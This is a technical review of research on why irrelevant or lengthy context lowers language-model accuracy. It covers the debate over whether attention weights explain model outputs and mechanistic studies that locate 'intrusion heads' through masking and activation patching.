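They split short problems into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (programming) and a task they made up, which was to add three out of 50 listed numbers. In one experiment they masked every filler token, so attention to distractors was exactly zero and the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short problem. With 30,000 masked tokens, both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still did worse on all four tasks than they did on the short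 problems, by 7.9 to 50 percentage points.

The table compares this with three other conditions in which the filler was visible: essays, whitespace between the evidence and the question, and whitespace before both. The figures are points of accuracy lost at 30,000 tokens.

| Model and task | Essays | Whitespace between | Masked filler | Whitespace in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
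| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Du and colleagues also checked whether the models could still find the evidence. They asked for a word-for-word recital and counted only exact matches. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama recited 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, as many as it did without the essays, yet its accuracy on those problems fell from 63% to 39%. (Retrieval wasn't perfect everywhere. Mistral's recital score on MMLU fell by 29 points at the same length.)

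Du and colleagues conclude that the length of the input is harmful in itself. The masked runs are a serious problem for attention noise as a predictor, because it is zero in all of them, whether or not the model solves the problem. They are less of a problem for answer attention, because the score between two tokens in these models depends partly on the distance between them. The evidence may therefore have lost weight to the question or to an attention sink once it was 30,000 positions away. Du and colleagues didn't measure attention, and the recitals don't show whether this happened, because they come from separate runs with a different instruction. A model that can find the evidence when asked to repeat it may still give it little weight while solving the problem.

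### Does masking itself do the harm?

Liu objects that masked filler isn't a fair stand-in for length. Since nothing can attend to the masked tokens, deleting them and raising the position numbers of all later tokens by the number deleted gives the same result, as Liu confirmed on Llama. A prompt with 30,000 masked tokens is thus a short prompt whose position numbers jump by 30,000, which doesn't happen in training.

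To test the objection, Liu compared masked and visible filler in the secret-code task. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible didn't lower accuracy at all. Across all three kinds of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% with the filler visible and 48% to 54% with it masked. In this task at least, the model did much worse when it couldn't attend to the irrelevant text. The effect was much smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a loss of 0.1 to 0.4 from masking, so its size varies between models.

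This reply is convincing for retrieval. Masking both removes the distractors and creates a gap, and the gap alone can greatly harm performance. The masked runs therefore can't show that length is harmful by itself, but they do show that a model can fail without attending to any distractor.

### What remains open for reasoning tasks

Liu's reply is weaker for the kinds of problem that Du and colleagues used. When Liu repeated their masking test on 1,000 MMLU questions, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so the original finding holds up on other models. Liu ran the matching test with visible neutral filler only on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and only up to 4,096 tokens. It scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral filler and 53.9% with the filler masked. The order is the same as in retrieval, but the differences are small, and the prompts are an eighth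 as long as those where masking hurt retrieval most.

Liu lists whitespace as the only visible filler that Du and colleagues used, but their main experiment left ordinary essays visible, and the essays reduced accuracy more than masking did in six of the eight comparisons in the table. This is evidence against the idea that masking did harm only by creating a gap in the positions, because filling the gap with visible text should then have removed most of the loss, as it did for the secret codes. Essays might be more distracting than random numbers or a repeated sentence, which would mean that irrelevant text that doesn't resemble the evidence can distract a model from a maths problem even though it doesn't distract one from copying a code.

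Whitespace is harder to explain in this way, since it has no content to confuse with the evidence. The runs with whitespace in front are especially hard to explain on Liu's account, because Du and colleagues measured losses of 7 to 20 points with no masking and no gap between the evidence and the question. Liu also found that whitespace lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, far below the 57.5% with neutral text of the same length, although it did no harm at 2,048 tokens. Liu accepts that length may matter for reasoning. But neutral text of the same length did much less damage, so whitespace is probably harmful because thousands of spaces in a row are so unusual, and the losses it causes may not be due to length.

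Added whitespace affects larger models less. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. On GSM8K, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. Du and colleagues' figures for Claude look unreliable, because its scores for sums and programming are identical at every length. Its reported MMLU score of about 15% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many answers were in the wrong format.

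Du and colleagues' remedy was to have the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. At 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The new prompt removes the distractors, the distance and the length all at once, so this result doesn't show which of them caused the lower score either.

Measuring answer attention in these runs would help explain the models' errors. If the evidence kept its attention weight in the problems the models got wrong, the errors would have to come from how the models used the evidence after finding it. If its weight fell along with accuracy, even when the filler was masked or blank, then answer attention would predict failures that attention noise misses. Liu measured attention only on the secret codes, where the model has nothing to work out once it has found the evidence.

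## Do attention weights explain why a model gave its answer?

Suppose a prompt contains the river's code and a rival statement, and the model answers with the rival's code. Reporting that one head gave the rival 60% of its attention only describes what the software computed. Saying that models usually answer wrongly when a rival gets that much attention is a prediction, which Liu's trials support. Saying that the model gave the wrong code because the head attended to the rival is a causal explanation. It implies that the answer would have been different if the head had attended elsewhere, which a correlation can't establish.

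The dispute over attention is mostly about the causal claim that the weights explain why a model gave its answer. It began in 2019 with studies of small text classifiers, and some of the results depend on how those classifiers work.

### The case against attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) sets two conditions for attention weights to explain an output. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should produce a different output.

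They mainly tested recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions, so each word's vector also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into an answer. For comparison, they trained a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

They measured a word's importance by deleting it and by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A tau of 0.4 means two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs. The table gives averages, with a range where the two classes in a dataset differ.

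| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and deletion, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

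Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words, ranked in arbitrary order, could lower these figures. But this should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion. That agreement was still higher than attention's agreement with either measure, by 0.2 or more on average.

To test the second condition, they kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. They found other weights that favoured "was" but left the probability at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the probability by a median of only 0.006. They found similar alternative weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes are decisive.

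In an extreme case, a recurrent network could copy "this review is negative" into every word's vector before attention is applied. Any set of attention weights would then give the same average, so the weights couldn't explain the output.

### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlations but object to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. For an average IMDb review, which has 179 tokens, they could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

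They point out that some of the tasks hardly need attention. Forcing all the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960. (F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right.) Retraining with other random seeds also changed the attention weights considerably for patients without diabetes. The alternative weights for those patients are therefore less surprising, but the original weights were also partly due to chance.

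For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete alternative models to give the same outputs as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They then used each model's weights as a fixed guide for a simple network that has no access to context. They argue that if the alternative weights are equally good explanations, those weights should guide the simple network equally well.

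| Task | Original model | Alternative model | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, alternative's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

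The alternative weights were much worse guides on three of the four tasks. On film reviews they were worse than equal weights. So ordinary training leads a model to attend more to words that are informative on their own.

But this diagnostic tests whether the weights are useful to another model, not whether they explain the model they came from. The alternative model for film reviews scored 0.905 with attention very far from the original's. Presumably it had moved the information about the review into the vectors it attended to, where a network without context couldn't access it. Its weights could accurately describe how it worked and still be useless to the simple network.

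Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains an answer depends on what counts as an explanation. A plausible explanation has to make sense to a person, and a faithful one has to match what produced the output. They think attention can still provide plausible explanations, but they warn against treating it as the one faithful explanation. The two sides disagree less about faithfulness than the titles of their papers suggest.

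### Removing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer. This standard is easier to meet because it ignores how the network built those vectors. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

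In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, only removing the most-attended sentence changed the classification in 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, while only removing a random sentence changed it in 1% to 3%. Neither removal changed it in 84% to 90%. Attention therefore contains some information about a sentence's importance, but the most-attended sentence usually wasn't necessary. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, so a model can use one of them without depending on it.

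They also removed items one at a time until the classification changed, ordering them either by attention or by gradient. For every model whose vectors included context, the gradient ordering required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ordering did. Redundant sentences can't easily explain this result, because they affect both orderings. In models without context, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees much better with other measures when each vector represents only one word.

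### From small classifiers to language models

The figures from these experiments don't carry over directly to transformers. The classifiers had one attention layer just before the output, so a researcher could replace its weights and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In a language model, changing the attention weights in an early layer also changes the vectors and attention weights in every later layer. Most of the classifiers also chose between a few classes, whereas a language model asked to find a secret code must produce one particular string. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights changed the outputs of Jain and Wallace's models much more when the model had to pick its answer from a CNN article.

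The type of attention may matter too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) compared attention weights with how much each vector reveals about the output. The two matched more closely for additive attention, an older design that computes scores with a small neural network, than for the dot-product attention used in transformers. But in the paper's classification tasks, the dot-product version used a single learned vector instead of a query, and Jain and Wallace found similar results for both types.

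The finding about context is more likely to carry over, because transformers mix information between tokens in every layer.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested attention directly in seven language models on four classification tasks. It kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived, then did the same for 50 random sets of the same size. Attention beat more than half of the random sets in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task, with win rates from 44% to 95% across all 28. Gradients did so in only 14, often because they favoured words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. For these models, disagreement with gradients is therefore weak evidence against attention as an explanation.

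The result also depends on how the researcher removes words. Basu and Chakraborty tested Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Attention beat 86% of the random sets when they deleted the other words, but only 43% when they replaced those words with words from other examples. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention beat about 77% with either method. In three models, they found no correlation between how well an explanation preserved the prediction and how well it matched the words that people had marked as important, so such a match is not evidence that attention is faithful.

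A further, formal objection is that in long prompts many sets of weights can give exactly the same head output. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reply that the formal arguments against using attention as an explanation are incorrect. They isolate the part of the attention matrix that affects the output and report that it has a causal role in tasks that require context. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side has definitive theoretical support.

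### Large weights on small vectors

Because a large weight on a small value vector has little effect, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token adds to the head's output:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

$W_O v_j$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. If a separator token has a weight of 0.80 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.08. A word with a weight of 0.10 and a transformed vector of length 2 has a contribution of length 0.20. The separator therefore contributes less than half as much as the word, despite having eight times the attention weight.

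Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the separator token received very large weights but contributed little. The larger its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. The vectors of common words were also shorter than those of rare words, although attention weights hardly depended on how common a word was. In a translation model, contribution lengths matched German words to their English translations more accurately than attention weights did.

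A long vector that points in the wrong direction may have no effect on the logit of the right answer, so length alone isn't enough. Gema and colleagues' score avoids this problem for a single head.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) deleted sentences from the prompts of different models and compared the effects. In a representative pair, the sizes of the resulting changes to the residual stream correlated strongly between the two models ($r^2 = 0.86$), but the directions in which those changes pushed the answer correlated weakly ($r^2 = 0.20$). When single words were deleted instead of sentences, agreement between models on the effects fell from 0.45 to 0.17, while agreement between their attention weights hardly changed. Two models can therefore attend to similar words and use them differently.

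### Information that has moved to other tokens

Tokens absorb information from earlier ones, so a head in a later layer may be able to retrieve a secret code by attending to the full stop after it. An attention map would then show almost no weight on the code itself.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout. It multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up the paths. Because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, rollout first averages the attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part that a token keeps:

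$$\hat A = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $R$ estimates how much of each original token ends up in each final vector. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out the sum for two layers and three tokens, and a similar example shows how much difference the sum makes.

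Suppose in layer 1 the full stop gives the code 0.8 of its attention and itself 0.2, while the code and the last token attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the last token gives 0.05 to the code, 0.60 to the full stop and 0.35 to itself. If we average each layer's weights with the identity matrix, the direct path from the code has a weight of 0.025 and the path through the full stop has a weight of $0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.12$. The code's total share is 0.145, and more than four-fifths of it comes through the full stop. A researcher who treated punctuation as irrelevant context would have counted most of this useful attention as noise.

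Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular. They replaced each word with an unknown-word token, measured the effect on the prediction, and correlated the results with attention.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
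|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Raw attention was informative in the first layer, where each vector still represented mostly one word, and nearly useless in the middle layers. Rollout worked best in the last layers. But neither measure worked well on a pretrained sentiment model. In its final layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and in language models it favours early tokens because every later token can attend to them.

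### Contributions that later layers cancel

Even knowing exactly what a head adds to the residual stream isn't enough to tell how it will affect the answer, because later components can cancel it. Suppose a head copies a rival's code and raises that code's logit by 2.0, then a later head or feed-forward block lowers it by 1.8. The net effect is only 0.2. The first head's attention map would look like clear evidence of distraction, although the model had almost completely corrected for it.

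Conversely, a head might add a vector that has no direct effect on any logit but that a later layer uses to find the answer. In both cases, the effect of the attention depends on calculations that don't appear in the attention map.

### Words that steer the output

Jiang and colleagues recently found that influential words also received more attention in Qwen-3.5-4B. They call an earlier word a pivot word if deleting it changes the model's top prediction for the next word, and the change involves the word the model actually wrote. Pivot words received 1.7 to 4.1 times the average attention, depending on the benchmark, while other words received at most 0.75 times the average.

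So attention helps identify influential words, at least in that model. But part of the relation may be due to distance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) found that average attention in three small models was 38% to 52% lower at a distance of ten tokens than at five. If pivot words tend to be close to the word they affect, they would get more attention for that reason alone. Jiang and colleagues compare the attention pivot words get with the average for all earlier words, not with the average for words at the same distance, although they find that some distant words have strong effects.

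Many pivot words seem irrelevant to the question. The models often answered that deleting them would not change the next word. The two Qwen models gave this answer for 31% to 80% of pivot words, depending on the benchmark, and the two Gemma models for 11% to 46%. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried suppressing words in the prompt by setting their stored keys and values to zero before the model generated its answer again. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

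| Model | No suppression | Most-attended 5% of tokens | Least-attended 5% of tokens | Most influential word judged irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 67.5 | 66.8 | 68.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 76.2 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.9 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.5 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 79.6 |

Suppressing the most-attended tokens lowered the average for every model, but this may not mean that attention had picked the wrong words. In another experiment, suppressing the single word with the greatest measured influence cut Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 72.3% to 44.2%, while suppressing the most-attended tokens left it at 72.6%. The most influential word in a maths problem is often a number that the model needs, so identifying it accurately makes suppression more harmful.

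The method in the last column works better because it has the model identify which influential words are irrelevant and suppresses only the top one. The instructions tell the model that numbers are almost always necessary and common words such as "the" are almost always filler, so much of the benefit may come from leaving the numbers unsuppressed. Neither attention nor measured influence can distinguish a harmful word from a necessary one without some judgement about what the question requires.

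### Learning which heads to trust

Instead of averaging attention over all heads, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much to rely on each one. Their method, AT2, gives every part $s$ of the prompt a score:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\,\bar a_h(s)$$

Here $\bar a_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_h$ is the learned coefficient for that head. Suppose one head gives the evidence 0.50 and a distractor 0.05, while another gives them 0.02 and 0.60. The plain average is 0.26 for the evidence and 0.33 for the distractor. With coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.05 for the second, the scores are 0.50 and 0.08.

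To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues block attention to random parts of a prompt and record how the probability of the original response changes. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. They can then use the model's attention weights to score a new response without any further blocking.

They compared AT2 with direct ablation, which blocks random parts of each new prompt and estimates the effect of every part from the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7B reasoning model, AT2 performed about as well as direct ablation with many runs per response. It consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Computing AT2's scores took less than half the time of one ordinary run, whereas direct ablation needed at least 32 runs for similar quality. The coefficients worked nearly as well when learned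 from a general dataset as when learned from examples of the task itself.

This is the best evidence that attention weights contain reliable information about which words influence a response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve answers on HotpotQA, where most of the passages are distractors. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by direct ablation with 32 runs.

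AT2 predicts the effect of an intervention, but it still uses attention to do so. A head that doesn't affect the answer could have a large coefficient because it attends to the same words as heads that do. The scores estimate what would happen if the model couldn't attend to a passage at all, not what would happen if one head's attention weights changed. A high score on a distractor shows that the distractor influenced the response, but not that it caused an error.

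*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning about images. It describes a predictor that uses the average attention of each head to estimate how blocking a region of an image would affect part of the model's reasoning. The researchers trained it only on samples with correct final answers, so anyone using such a predictor to study distraction would first need to check that it also works when the model is wrong.

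### Changing the attention weights

A causal claim about attention needs an experiment that changes the weights. Dangal and Shakya ran one on function words, which here include articles, prepositions and punctuation. They first found that adding commas at clause boundaries helped models predict words 40 to 80 tokens later, so these tokens seem to matter. They then added a fixed amount to the attention score of every function word, in all heads and layers, to see whether more attention to them would also help.

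At the largest setting, attention to function words rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't change measurably in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and the gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Preliminary evidence suggested harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is mostly descriptive, and that function words contribute through the information in their vectors rather than through how much attention they receive.

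The experiment is good evidence against assuming that raising average attention improves a model, but it leaves open whether attention in particular heads causes particular errors. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas the predictions that did not improve depended on words 40 to 90 tokens away. The rise was also small for the change they made, since adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. They tested each LLaMA model with only two random seeds. Most importantly, they changed every head at once, so any benefit in the few heads that retrieve information could have been offset by damage in the others.

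## Which parts of a model carry the damage from irrelevant text?

When "Computers are useful" comes before "The capital of Germany is", the logit of "Berlin" falls by 1.1. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues trace part of such losses to a small set of attention heads. The information these heads copy from the irrelevant sentence raises the logits of words related to computers but barely lowers that of "Berlin". The right answer's logit falls mainly because the question's own words contribute less to it. On four harder tasks, blocking the attention of about ten selected heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, but that result is only loosely connected to this mechanism.

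### What an intervention can show

Dangal and Shakya raised attention in every head at once. Narrower experiments change only a few heads. Researchers can set a head's output to zero or mask its attention to chosen tokens. They can also patch the head, replacing its output with its output from another run, such as a run of the same question without the irrelevant text.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that putting a clean value into a damaged run tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer, while putting a damaged value into a clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Berlin", and irrelevant text disables both. Patching in the clean output of either head restores the answer, but damaging one head in the clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other head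 still works. If the model needs both heads, patching in one clean output doesn't restore the answer, but damaging one head in the clean run does change it.

Disabling a head can also make it look less important than it is, because later heads sometimes make up for much of the loss (about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite).

A successful patch doesn't show where the damage began. A clean value from layer 20 depends on clean values in all the layers before it, so it can undo damage that started much earlier. Masking can miss information that passed between two tokens before the masked layer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) notes this problem and reduces it by masking a range of layers.

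### Restoring the middle layers

Kukreja and colleagues studied five base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They put irrelevant text in front of factual prompts, either a short sentence or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens. They rejected paragraphs that mentioned the prompt's subject or answer, or contained words close in meaning to the answer.

The models still retrieved information about the subject when irrelevant text was present. The feed-forward blocks added attributes of Germany to the token "Germany" about as strongly as they did without it. Some middle-layer heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a stated answer and only about 1% to unrelated filler, but the team had chosen these heads partly for ignoring irrelevant text.

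To locate the damage, they patched all the heads in the middle third of the layers, replacing each head's output at the last token with its output when the prompt contained only the question. The table shows how much of the change in the right answer's logit this reversed. The last column shows how much of the gain from helpful context it removed.

| Model | Short text: change in logit | Reversed | Long text: change in logit | Reversed | Helpful gain removed |
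|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | 61% | −1.88 | 54% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | 57% | −1.57 | 60% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | 90% | −1.23 | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | 41% | −1.72 | 53% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | 72% | −0.48 | −6% | 33% |

In four of the models, the patch recovered 41% to 90% of the lost logit. In Qwen, however, short irrelevant text raised the logit, and the patch removed 72% of that gain. The patch recovered none of the logit that Qwen lost with long text.

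The team then masked the same heads' attention from the last token to the irrelevant text, instead of patching their outputs. This raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, so most of the damage in these heads' outputs doesn't come from information they take directly from the irrelevant text at the last token. The question tokens may already have picked up some information from that text in earlier layers, and the last token's own vector has also changed. Patching reverses all of these effects, while masking removes only the direct effect of attending to the irrelevant text.

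The result doesn't show that the damage starts in the middle layers. When the team patched both the heads and the feed-forward blocks, patching the first third of the layers recovered at most 22% of any loss, while patching the last third recovered 69% to 115%. The outputs of later layers contain more of the completed computation from the clean run, so patching them would tend to recover more wherever the damage began.

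The drop in the right answer's logit also overstates the harm from short texts. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output unchanged. In Llama, the right answer's logit fell by 1.45, but its lead over the strongest competitor fell by only 0.28, because the competitor's logit fell too. In Mistral, the logit fell by 0.71 and the lead by 0.11. Long texts did more harm, cutting Llama's lead by 1.20.

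### Finding the intrusion heads

To find individual heads involved in the loss, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head a score that multiplies its attention to the irrelevant text by the support for the right answer that it has lost:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_h^{(i)}\,\max\left(0,\; d_{h,\text{clean}}^{(i)} - d_{h,\text{irr}}^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $n_h$ is the head's attention noise, measured from the last token. The two $d$ terms are the head's direct contributions to the right answer's logit without and with the irrelevant text, and $N$ is the number of test cases. A head that gives the irrelevant text 0.40 of its attention and whose contribution drops from 0.5 to 0.2 scores 0.12. A head with an attention noise of 0.90 scores zero if its contribution doesn't drop.

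The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. In the four larger models, 14 to 19 of the top twenty are in the last third of the layers. A high score only shows that attention and loss occur together, so the researchers tested the top twenty heads by patching in their clean outputs. On prompts not used to select the heads, this recovered 18% to 93% of the lost logit, depending on the model and text. Patching twenty random heads recovered less than 5%.

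### What the heads take from the irrelevant text

The central finding comes from splitting each head's output into a part $P_h$ from the irrelevant text and a part $U_h$ from all other tokens. The table compares prompts with and without a short irrelevant text for twenty intrusion heads per model. The team chose these heads after excluding the forty heads with the highest retrieval scores.

| Model | Right answer: from irrelevant text | Right answer: from other tokens | Irrelevant words: from irrelevant text | Irrelevant words: from other tokens |
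|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.32 | +2.19 | +0.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.66 | +1.51 | +0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −2.91 | +5.22 | +1.86 |

What the heads take from "Computers are useful" is thus close to neutral towards "Berlin". It promotes "computers" and associated words, while the support for "Berlin" that used to come from the rest of the prompt shrinks. (The figures measure how far the heads' outputs point towards each word. They don't translate directly into changes in the final logit, which fell by only 0.38 in GPT-2 XL.)

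In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, most of the lost support came from the subject (such as "Germany") and the relation words (such as "capital"). In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest loss came from the last token ("is" in the example). The subject's contribution rose slightly in Llama. The last token also carries information from earlier text, so some of the loss that appears to come from the question may be indirect damage from the irrelevant text.

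Much of the lost support for the right answer also seems to come from having any text in front of the question, rather than from irrelevant sentences in particular. When the team compared irrelevant sentences with neutral filler of the same length instead of with the bare question, much of that loss disappeared, but the promotion of irrelevant words remained.

### Why blocking attention strengthens the remaining reads

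If a head can't attend to the irrelevant text, its other attention weights must grow, because they still have to sum to 1. Before masking, the head's output is $o_h = P_h + U_h$. Masking removes $P_h$ and divides the remaining weights by $1-n_h$, so the output becomes $U_h/(1-n_h)$. The change is

$$o_h^{\text{mask}} - o_h = -P_h + \frac{n_h}{1-n_h}\,U_h$$

Suppose a head gives 0.40 of its attention to "Computers are useful", 0.30 to the question and 0.30 to the attention sink. Masking the irrelevant sentence raises the other two weights to 0.50 each. If the question's words had added 0.6 to the logit of "Berlin" through this head, they now add 1.0. Masking can thus restore some of the lost support for "Berlin" even though the irrelevant text never directly lowered its logit. This calculation is exact only if the head's inputs stay the same, and masking the text in earlier heads changes the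 inputs of later ones.

Kukreja and colleagues tested the two effects separately. With long irrelevant text in GPT-2 XL, removing $P_h$ alone raised the probability of the right answer by about 17%, strengthening $U_h$ alone raised it by 15%, and doing both raised it by 32%. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing both raised it by 0.6% with short text and lowered it by about 2% with long text. Masking strengthens the other reads only slightly in a head that gives the irrelevant text little attention. With a noise of 0.09, for example, they grow by 10%.

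### Masking ten heads on harder tasks

The team used factual prompts to choose about ten intrusion heads per model, again excluding retrieval heads. They then masked these heads' attention to the added context on four other tasks. Two were the maths tests with irrelevant statements, GSM-IC and GSM-DC. The other two were HotpotQA with extra Wikipedia passages and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, with extra abstracts. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered.

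| Task | About ten heads masked | Top twenty heads masked | Final position patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking the top twenty heads probably recovered less than masking the top ten because the larger set includes heads that also retrieve useful evidence. On factual recall, where the prompt contains no evidence to retrieve, masking twenty helped more. In Llama, it raised the right answer's logit by about 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for masking ten.

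Irrelevant text had lowered the logit by 1.45 to 1.88, and masking the ten heads recovered only 0.01 of that on the kind of prompt used to find them. This is a problem for the explanation. Yet the same mask raised Llama's GSM-IC accuracy from 47% to 59%. The mask may help more on harder tasks because their distractors look more like evidence, and because a small change in logits can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The accuracy gains show that masking these heads is useful, but they don't confirm that the mechanism found in factual recall causes the errors in maths problems.

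The gains are also uneven. On HotpotQA, the mask changed the four models' scores by between −4 and +4 points with four extra passages, but raised them by 20 to 34 points with eight. On PubMedQA with two extra abstracts, Mistral stayed at 58% and Qwen at 48%, far below their clean scores of 86% and 74%. The paper's appendix gives a lower PubMedQA recovery of 45.3% when it compares all the interventions under the same conditions. That figure would lower the overall average to about 52%.

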